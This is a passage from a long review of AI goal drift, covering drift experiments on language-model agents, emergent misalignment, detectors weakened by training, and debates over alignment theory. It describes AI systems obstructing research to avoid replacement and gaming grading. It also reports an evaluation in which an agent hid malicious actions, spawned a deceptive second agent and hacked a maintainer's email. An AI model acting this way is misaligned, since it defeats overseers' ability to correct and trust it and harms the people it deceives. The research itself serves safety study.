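Whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself and aligning its successors. Salib thinks they will probably emerge in that order, because each is harder than the last. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that when AI reaches roughly human ability, progress will level off until somebody solves alignment, at least if the AI systems can influence it. In the most dangerous orders, AI learns to align its successors early, but Salib argues that if alignment were that easy, people would probably solve it soon too.

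AI systems' individual reluctance to improve themselves would not be enough to stop them if they raced each other. Salib thinks they could cooperate more easily than people, since they might show each other their code and only a few would be capable of self-improvement at first. They might also sabotage human research to keep humans from building more capable systems.

The risk must also outweigh the benefit. Suppose an AI can achieve 10 units of its goal alone, while a successor would achieve 100 if it shared the goal and none otherwise. The AI should build the successor if the chance that it will share the goal is above 10%. If developers are about to replace the AI, it might achieve only 2 units alone, and any chance above 2% would be enough. Salib treats the threat of replacement as a further reason for AI systems to obstruct research. But a system that cannot obstruct the research has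 a reason to take part in it and try to pass on its own goal.

The argument also applies only to AI systems that decide for themselves whether to self-improve, not to systems that people use as tools to improve AI. Salib accepts that people could push ahead regardless. The coding agents that Wang and colleagues describe already edit their own code, but researchers set them up to do so, so they do not refute a prediction about what AI would do if it could choose. They do make successors a practical matter, and developers cannot count on the reluctance Salib predicts to slow such work down.

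## Value and goal drift measured in language models

Without a proof that a language model will keep its goal, developers have to measure whether it does. They can give a model a written goal, let it work for a long time and count how often its choices serve something else. They can also save copies of a model during training and ask each copy the same questions.

### Drift within a single run

Arike and colleagues had models manage a simulated investment fund under a standing instruction either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Some stocks served only the first goal and the rest served only the second. The models then received news articles and emails that encouraged them to pursue the other goal without ordering them to switch. The most effective messages appealed to the models' helpfulness, for example by arguing that higher profits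 would help pension funds.

Each agent also did a baseline run without pressure. If φ_b is the share of its available budget that it put into the right stocks in the baseline run, and φ_e is the share under pressure, its drift score is

$$GD=\max(0,\;\varphi_b-\varphi_e)$$

An agent whose share falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. Subtracting from the baseline means that an agent isn't penalised for investing poorly if it does so even without pressure.

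When the instruction only stated the goal, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agent to completely ignore the competing goal nearly eliminated this drift.

In a harder test, Arike and colleagues told the agent to pursue profits first, as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and to switch to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. The first phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The researchers then scored the next ten steps. They added a second score for inaction, which measured how much of the portfolio was still in high-emission stocks at the end, compared with the baseline.

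Drift grew with the length of the first phase in every model. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell what it already held.

The instruction might have less effect simply because so much text follows it. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and drift was mostly much lower. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of these replies. The agents therefore seem to drift more because they copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour than because the instruction is far back in the context. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so they call the evidence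 suggestive.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at or near zero drift through 30 steps of pressure in the first test. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. In the goal-switching test with a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps of taking over. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

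Menon and colleagues repeated the tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Deaths in the queue and messages urging it to put the sickest first pressured it to change that ranking. Most models recovered from inherited drift in this setting, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. An agent that gave in would count as having drifted, though many people would prefer its new ranking.

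In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, each programming agent completed 12 tasks in a row while comments in the files argued against one of its standing rules. GPT-5 mini increasingly broke a rule that favoured speed over repeated security checks, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. More worryingly, Grok Code Fast 1 gave up a privacy rule when comments argued that anonymous data was less useful.

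Much longer runs can fail in other ways. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes tests in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the model's working memory filling up. They look more like a loss of competence than a change of goal.

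### Values at successive stages of training

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it on sample answers. They then apply preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred kind more likely. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout this process and gave them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. If *v_t*(*s*) is the average probability of stance *s* in the copy saved at time *t*, the drift between two copies is

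$$M_s(t,t')=v_{t'}(s)-v_t(s)$$

Most of the drift came from training on sample answers. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Almost all of that change happened in the first 9% of the training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15 instead. Developers typically use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the shifts in opinion were a side effect.

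Preference optimisation on two standard datasets then changed the models' stances little, because the better and worse answers in most pairs took similar stances and differed mainly in style. Bhatia and colleagues wrote new pairs that took opposite stances. Training on these with a method called DPO raised one model's support for immigration by 0.53 when its earlier training already leaned that way. PPO, which penalises departures from the earlier model, hardly changed the model's stance.

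Training can also exaggerate the opinions in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, using questions on which the groups' majorities disagreed. On questions covered in training, the models usually favoured the larger group by more than its share of the data. With a 70–30 mixture, for example, they tended to side with the larger group more than 70% of the time. The effect was weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

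Removing a learned preference was sometimes difficult. A second round of training on a balanced mix of sample answers brought the model back to an even split, but DPO on the same mix barely changed its preference. These experiments measure answers to survey questions, and a model that gives partisan answers might still carry out a user's task impartially.

Comparing only a model's first and last checkpoints can hide changes during training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think on 76 scenarios about behaviours that Omohundro's argument would predict, such as evading shutdown or self-copying. Most of the checkpoints came from a stage of training that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. GPT-4o, acting as judge, flagged these behaviours in 25% of responses after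 training on sample answers, 46% early in the reward stage and 12% at the end. Between the first and last of these checkpoints, the behaviour disappeared from 13 scenarios and appeared in three new ones.

The rise and fall depend heavily on the judge. At the peak, a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 55% of the responses. Unrelated verdicts would agree on 46–54%, depending on how many responses the second judge flagged. At the end, the two agreed on 88%, but a judge that flagged nothing would have matched GPT-4o equally often, because GPT-4o flagged only nine of the 76 responses. Neither figure is good evidence that the two judges were detecting the same behaviour.

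### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow subject can change its behavior on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on answers that contained insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then also behaved badly when asked general questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists answers that told users to electrocute themselves or argued for the eradication of humanity. Secure code did not have this effect, and insecure code lost most of its effect when the training examples presented it as material for a security course. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it by training models on bad medical and financial advice and by rewarding them for cheating on tasks.

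A leading explanation is that the model already contains harmful personas, characters it learned to imitate from the text it was first trained on, and that narrow training strengthens them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this on Qwen2.5-14B, using a small set of directions identified in the model's activations before any harmful training. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it as high as 45.4%.

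Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, induced misalignment rates of up to 62% in four other models by strengthening single persona features. Adjusting features could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. Fine-tuning on human-written documents linked to these personas did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which questions it will later answer badly.

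These experiments manipulate the suspected cause directly, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation. They suggest that narrow training changes how readily a model takes on a character it could already play. It is less clear that the model has acquired a goal that would guide it through a long task.

Most studies of emergent misalignment report the share of a model's answers to a few questions that a judge labels misaligned. Domingues and colleagues instead measure eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans, with 3,202 test items. They leave out items on the subject of the harmful training, since a model trained to give bad medical advice is expected to give more of it. They also compare most of the models with control models trained on good answers to the same prompts. Across eight models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates of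 misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Researchers also disagree about how easily the damage can be undone. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it against the second round of risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the risky advice corrupted the model again.

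Other repairs may hide the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports experiments with three: diluting the harmful data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour outright. The repaired models did well on general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their harmful training.

### Changes to memory, successors and answers

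Agents that work for a long time often replace older parts of their record with a summary to save space. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave seven models standing rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break those rules. No model did so when it had the full record, but after one round of summarising, the models broke the rules 30% of the time. In a more detailed check on five of the models, they broke the rule in 38% of cases when the summary left it out, and never when the summary kept it.

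Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek's model. Copying the rule word for word into each new record, which added about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero in the main tests. The agent had lost an instruction, although an agent that starts emailing strangers can seem from outside to have drifted.

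Successor models can inherit traits that are not visible in their training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. After they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, a student model trained on the rest could still become misaligned. Liu and colleagues likewise found that political preferences passed from teacher to student through training data that contained no explicit opinion questions. Filtering out harmful or partisan text would not have prevented either result.

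Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to limit drift while Qwen3-8B improved its work over up to 20 cycles. Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in the outputs' meaning (weighted 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). They learned the weights from a small set of examples that people had labelled for drift. A separate check counts violations of each task's rules, such as a ban on made-up facts. The process stops if the index passes 0.44, if the model breaks all the rules, or if the model seems too likely to lose its earlier gains.

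| Type of task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that a model can improve itself while staying aligned. The index is weak evidence for this because it measures changes in text. When a model corrects a wrong answer, the meaning changes and the index can rise, though the model's goal may not have changed. A model that pursued a new goal in its usual style might barely affect the index. The averages are also low partly because any run that passed 0.44 had to stop. The rule violations are more informative, and over half of them were fabrications.

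The reported results are also inconsistent. Sahoo and colleagues say in one place that 27.5% of the tasks converged, meaning that the quality of the work stopped changing, and in another that 91.5% did, but they give the same count of 173 out of 189 both times. They also report 3,780 cycles in total, or 20 per task, although runs should have ended at convergence, which came after about eight cycles on average. Each run improved the work on a single task, so the experiment doesn't show whether a goal would survive repeated changes to a model's weights.

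### Why a changed score need not be a changed goal

These scores all measure behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given suitable assumptions about how the agent plans. An agent might score differently because it misread an instruction, lost an ability or copied a pattern, even if its goal stayed the same.

Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini appeared to drift in the investment task because it misread the original wording. The apparent drift disappeared when they stated explicitly that the budget included the stocks the model already held. A separate test of whether models obey the developer or the user when their orders conflict was a poor predictor of drift. Qwen3-235B followed the developer more often than most models but was among the most prone to drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user but were less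 prone to drift.

The goal a model reports may not match its behavior. In Arike and colleagues' experiments, the two agreed well. GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, usually stated the wrong goal at the end of a run, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But several of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested identified the right goal and still failed to carry it out. A questionnaire would not have revealed their drift, but researchers who scored only their portfolios could mistake poor execution for a change of goal.

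Results also depend on the scoring method. For the coding agents, a program that searched for forbidden patterns found violations that a judge looking for deliberate ones did not, so some may have been mistakes. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues in which changing the judge or cut-off substantially changed the misalignment rate for identical outputs. The usual rate also does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

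Changes in a model's weights are not yet a reliable sign that its behaviour is changing. Earlier researchers had linked the onset of emergent misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn in the first phase of their experiment but not in the later ones, although the model's behaviour kept changing.

A single score also doesn't show how hard a model's values are to change. Liu and colleagues tried five methods of changing models' answers, some by prompting and others by altering the weights. Among models that leaned Republican after two stages of training, those that already leaned Republican after the first stage changed 0–20% of their answers, depending on the method, while those that were neutral after the first stage changed 2–36%. Some of the gap may reflect stronger leanings in the first group, because each group pools models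 with a range of scores.

Even with perfect measurements, testers would have no agreed criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). The evidence that a model's goal had changed would be stronger if its stated aims, its choices in unfamiliar tasks and its internal representations all shifted in the same direction, and if the shift persisted after the conversation in which it appeared.

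### Selecting against fixed tests

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, explores the hypothesis that an aligned system will become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, unreliable tests. Under this hypothesis, long-term memory and further training keep changing the system's values. Developers fix only the misalignment they detect, so misalignment that the tests can't detect accumulates.

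Suppose that in each round, 1% of the aligned agents in a population become misaligned. Tests catch 90% of these, and developers replace them with aligned agents. The other 10% can fool the tests indefinitely. The aligned share then shrinks by 0.1% per round and falls to 37% after 1,000 rounds, though the test results look as good as they did at the start. If the tests caught 99%, the aligned share after 1,000 rounds would be 90%.

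Gradient descent can also weaken the test itself. In a toy model by Clymer and colleagues, a detector reads a system's true alignment *a* plus a bias *b*, up to a maximum of 1. Without noise, the reading is

$$D=\min(1,\;a+b)$$

Raising *a* or *b* by the same amount improves the detector's reading equally, so gradient descent raises both equally. Suppose true alignment, *a*, starts at 1 and *b* starts at 0, and a random change lowers *a* to 0.90. Training restores the reading to 1 by raising each by 0.05, which leaves *a* at 0.95. After ten such rounds, *a* is 0.50 and the detector still reads 1.

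Clymer and colleagues raise several objections to their own hypothesis, including that selection also favours stability. In their simulation of 10,000 agents, those that drifted quickly tended to get caught early, which left a larger share of slow-drifting agents. Alignment then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the loss between steps 100 and 1,000 was about as large as between steps 10 and 100. How much alignment survived depended on how many slow-drifting agents there were at the start.

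Random changes would tend to disturb an aligned system, but they would also tend to disturb a system that hides its misalignment from every test, because both are in unusual states. Drift would favour hidden misalignment only if there are far more ways to be covertly misaligned than aligned, training can move a system from one to the other without a visible loss of performance, and long training tends to end in the more numerous kind of state. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims.

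They judge that the hypothesis is probably false for current models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, had no training in harmlessness or honesty, yet its written reasoning seemed mostly benign. They also fine-tuned two models on neutral instructions and tested whether the models became more willing to break the law to protect themselves. Llama 3 70B changed little, while GPT-4o mini got worse and then better, which they could not explain. In support of the hypothesis, they cite evidence that training against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. The repaired models in *Knowingly Wrong* also show that misalignment can survive a correction that satisfies general tests, but that misalignment came from harmful data rather than random drift.

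A commenter on the post expects damage to a model's fine-tuning to push the model back towards plain text prediction, which might make it incoherent but would not give it a dangerous goal. Another thinks a model should be able to evade a good detector only by becoming less capable. The toy model supports this idea, because alignment no longer fell to zero when Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for biasing the detector. Developers could check whether a real detector has this property by training a model against it and seeing whether the model gets worse at other tasks.

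## Whether the three problems are central to alignment

Developers of today's models can find a fault, retrain the model and test it again without a general theory of goals or world models. The case for calling the three problems central is that this cycle gives no lasting assurance. It rests on four premises:

1. A capable agent revises its world model as it learns.
2. A goal about the world picks things out through that model.
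3. Proofs that a learning agent will act well generally assume that the truth is among its hypotheses.
4. Agents keep learning after release, and some help to build successors.

The first two premises imply that a goal that refers to the right things today may stop doing so when the agent's model changes. The third implies that a proof of good behaviour no longer applies once the agent meets something outside its hypotheses, which can happen just because other agents react to what it does. The fourth implies that developers can't rule out either failure with a single inspection before release. Good behaviour now therefore does not guarantee good behaviour later. Anyone who wants such a guarantee must solve the three problems or design around them, for example by freezing the agent's model or giving the agent a narrow task.

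The premises do not establish that every capable agent will act against its designers' intentions unless all three problems are solved. They leave open how often a change of model damages a goal, how much harm results, and whether people could repair it. Some guarantees also hold without the usual grain-of-truth assumption. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only a true partial description of the world, and an auditor who picks files at random needs no model of the system that is trying to fool them.

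Human values are a further reason for doubt. Demski and Garrabrant observe that everything people value belongs to high-level models of the world, so people can keep their values when their knowledge of the low level changes radically. For example, the discovery of quarks did not change anyone's love for their children. But they also ask what happens to values when the high-level model changes radically, and they offer no answer.

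### Three ways the problems combine

An agent sorts 100 stones for a client who wants every diamond, whatever its colour. It judges by transparency, so it keeps 70 clear diamonds and 20 pieces of moissanite and throws out ten black diamonds. After learning about crystal structure, it sorts the same stones again, keeps all 80 diamonds and throws out the moissanite. The agent wanted diamonds throughout, and its errors fell from 30 to none. But an auditor who compares the two sets of choices finds that 30 have changed and reports that the agent's values have drifted, and if the auditor restored the earlier version, the errors would return.

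The auditor could instead teach an earlier copy of the agent the same facts about crystals. If that copy then sorts the stones the new way, those facts explain the change. Whether the client would approve of the change is a separate question, as it was for carbon-14.

A wrong model of people can make an agent ignore the corrections that should keep its goal on track. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a robot arm that carries a cup too far above a table. A person keeps pushing the arm down, but none of the robot's hypotheses about what people want includes distance from the table. Standard methods ask which hypothesis best explains the pushes, not whether any of them does. For a finite set of possible inputs *u*, Bobu and colleagues' model of the person is

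$$P(u\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{-\beta C_\theta(u')}}$$

Here *C*_θ(*u*) is the cost of the input *u* under hypothesis θ, and β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows that cost. When β is 0, the person acts at random.

Suppose the person can either push the arm down or leave it alone, and every hypothesis treats a push as wasted effort with a penalty of 1. The probability of a push is 12% if β is 2 and 50% if β is 0, which means random behaviour. If the robot initially considers the two values equally likely, five pushes in a row make β = 0 about 1,300 times as probable as β = 2. Random pushes carry no information about what the person wants, so the robot keeps holding the cup high.

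Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot treat a low β as a sign that its hypotheses are inadequate. They tested this only on motion-planning tasks with small sets of hypotheses. They warn that a robot may still mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise, especially if its hypotheses are flexible enough to explain most inputs. They also assume that the person does not consider how the robot will respond. Someone who shoves the arm extra hard to make sure the robot responds would break that assumption, and the robot would then face the grain-of-truth problem as well.

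When an AI builds a successor, both systems face this difficulty. Suppose a diamond maker that represents the world as atoms builds a successor whose world model it cannot read. The maker can test the successor only on stones that the maker can judge. The successor has two categories that fit the word "diamond" on every stone the maker ever judged, but they differ for crystals under pressures the maker never considered.

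Neither the maker nor the successor can find out which category the other took the goal to mean. The maker may not even know which one it meant itself, since it never had to distinguish them to pursue its goal. If the successor later fills a planet's core with the wrong crystal, neither agent can tell whether the goal drifted or was ambiguous from the start.

### Who treats them as central

Soares and Fallenstein argue that where mistakes could cost lives, certain theoretical insights have to come first. They use chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the tree of possible games. Nobody could run the full search, but designers now knew what a practical program should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want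 a similar description of the task an intelligent agent faces in the real world.

Their agenda lists ontology identification and trust in smarter successors as technical problems, but the grain-of-truth problem is not among those it lists for highly reliable agents. They chose topics partly because researchers could make immediate progress on them and few others were working on them, so a place in the agenda does not mean that a topic matters most. MIRI later announced a second agenda, on advanced machine learning systems, and planned to give it about half of its research time. Demski and Garrabrant discuss all three problems along with others, such as how an agent should reason about actions it will not take and how it can stop its own subprocesses from working against it.

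*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes Soares's view that most of the alignment problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", rather than choosing the target. Soares expects the first powerful AI systems to be tangles of mechanisms with no clear place for a goal. Most of alignment would then consist of giving a system a goal that keeps its meaning and does not drift, whatever the goal was.

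Other researchers treat this kind of theory as less central. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, present it as one of four approaches to aligning superintelligent AI. The others are interpretability, value learning and iterated amplification, which strengthens a weak overseer by combining many copies of it.

Rice and Manheim find that even defenders of the theory disagree about why it matters. Some say only that it sheds light on a few relevant topics. Others compare trying to align AI without understanding agency to aiming for the Moon without calculus. The most ambitious hope for a theory exact enough to build an agent from scratch, or to predict any agent. Among the critics, Rohin Shah expects such theories to remain too imprecise to build on. Daniel Dewey points out that AIXI does not seem to have applied to real AI systems, and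 suspects that exact theories would take too many resources to apply. Most people in the debate still favour working on several approaches at once.

### Understanding human values and pursuing them

Critics have a newer argument based on language models. Barnett distinguishes between an AI understanding human values, giving people a usable function that rates outcomes much as a person would, and caring about the outcomes that the function rates highly. He accepts that MIRI's researchers always expected advanced AI to understand human values. But he thinks they also expected the function to be hard to obtain, and he argues that GPT-4 came close to providing it. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he intended, not what he literally asked.

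Soares once compared misaligned AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such tasks. He concludes that MIRI's researchers should consider alignment easier than they used to, though he does not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values. Like Christiano in his older objection to the diamond maker, he thinks the complexity of human values rules out only goals that programmers write by hand.

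In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replies that he never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. Getting an AI to prefer what people value is a different task from getting it to predict what they value. Another commenter notes that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, which nobody regards as progress on alignment. The reply to this is that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the decision-making system and follow its whole train of thought.

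Yudkowsky's reply shows that Barnett's function is not enough, which Barnett never claimed it was. Barnett's evidence does weaken one part of the case that the problems are central, because a goal can refer to the concepts of a system that uses human concepts fluently, whereas it had nothing to refer to in AIXI's unlabelled programs. However, a language model rates descriptions of outcomes. If it is told that the diamond is safely on its pedestal in the vault, it will rightly approve, even if the description came from a camera that a thief has rigged. Ontology identification is still needed to connect the model's concept of the diamond to what is really in the vault.

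Some commenters doubt that predicting can be separated so neatly from preferring. One asks what knowledge of GPT-4's inner workings could show that it merely predicts human preferences. Vojta Kovarik grants that current models care about people's preferences, but asks whether powerful models will do so robustly, without also caring about other things, under much stronger optimisation pressure.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that a language model's knowledge and values cannot be separated, because models learn from human argument, in which a good answer must be both factually correct and morally acceptable. On this view, a model running a paperclip factory might propose making paperclips from new materials but would never propose making them from human flesh.

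Experiments give some reason for doubt, since a model's fluent account of a value turns out to be poor evidence that it will act on that value. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten leading models a values questionnaire and 3,000 scenarios based on requests for advice on Reddit. The models made almost the same choices as one another in the scenarios, but the values they reported correlated only weakly, at 0.3, with the values their choices expressed. They also did up to 6.6% worse when they had to hold a given value than when they only had to select it. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, found that the gap between stated values and actions persists even when models reason explicitly. This gap need not indicate an alien goal, since the correlation for Huang and colleagues' 55 human participants was only 0.4.

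### Approximate models and continuing correction

People manage with rough models of the world, and perhaps AI systems can too. Rice and Manheim report that Christiano suspects the details of good reasoning are messy. If so, there may be no exact theory of it. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a rough version of AIXI would not be enough, because an agent inside its world also has to solve different kinds of problems, such as reasoning about itself.

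How much error an agent can tolerate depends partly on how hard it searches. Demski and Garrabrant discuss Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Suppose an agent's score for a plan is the plan's true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. On average, half of any high score is then error, so a plan that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The error does little harm here, because the plan with the highest score still has the highest expected value.

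Among extreme plans, however, a plan's score may be unrelated to its value, and a milder search may not reveal this. A Bayesian agent could allow for this if its prior described the errors correctly, but that is another realizability assumption. An approximate model may therefore be good enough for choosing among ordinary plans but not for searching through millions of strange ones.

A system that people keep correcting may not need a permanent guarantee. Suppose that each month a sound agent has a 2% chance of developing a fault in its goal, and people have a 50% chance of finding and fixing an existing fault. In the long run, the agent will be sound about 96% of the time. But the chance of at least one fault within five years is about 70%, which matters if a faulty agent could do irreversible harm in a month.

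The 50% also has to hold as agents become more capable, although Omohundro argues that such agents have a reason to resist correction. Soares and Fallenstein warn that an agent penalised for manipulation may find ways to manipulate people that the technical definition doesn't cover. An agent uncertain about the right values may learn from people and still resist any change to the rules by which it learns.

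Soares and Fallenstein also thought it unsafe to give this problem to a highly intelligent AI that has incentives to deceive its programmers. Developers may end up relying on AI for it anyway. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves.

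### Models that game their grading

Christiano's most urgent worry does not depend on any of the three problems. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for genuinely helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

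Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

This episode can be explained without a change of ontology, a missing hypothesis or a drifting goal. The agent could predict the maintainer's objections well enough to try to get round them. A model could learn to seek high scores early in training and keep that goal from then on. The failure resembles wireheading, since a score is a kind of reading, but a perfect method for translating goals between world models would not fix a training process that rewards the wrong thing.

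Christiano's timescale also leaves little room for slow theoretical work. He tells Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and he wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Rice and Manheim think Dewey's criticism implies a related objection, that the theory will be irrelevant if superintelligence arrives first. But if AI systems do take over alignment research, people will soon have successors whose world models they cannot read, as the diamond maker does.
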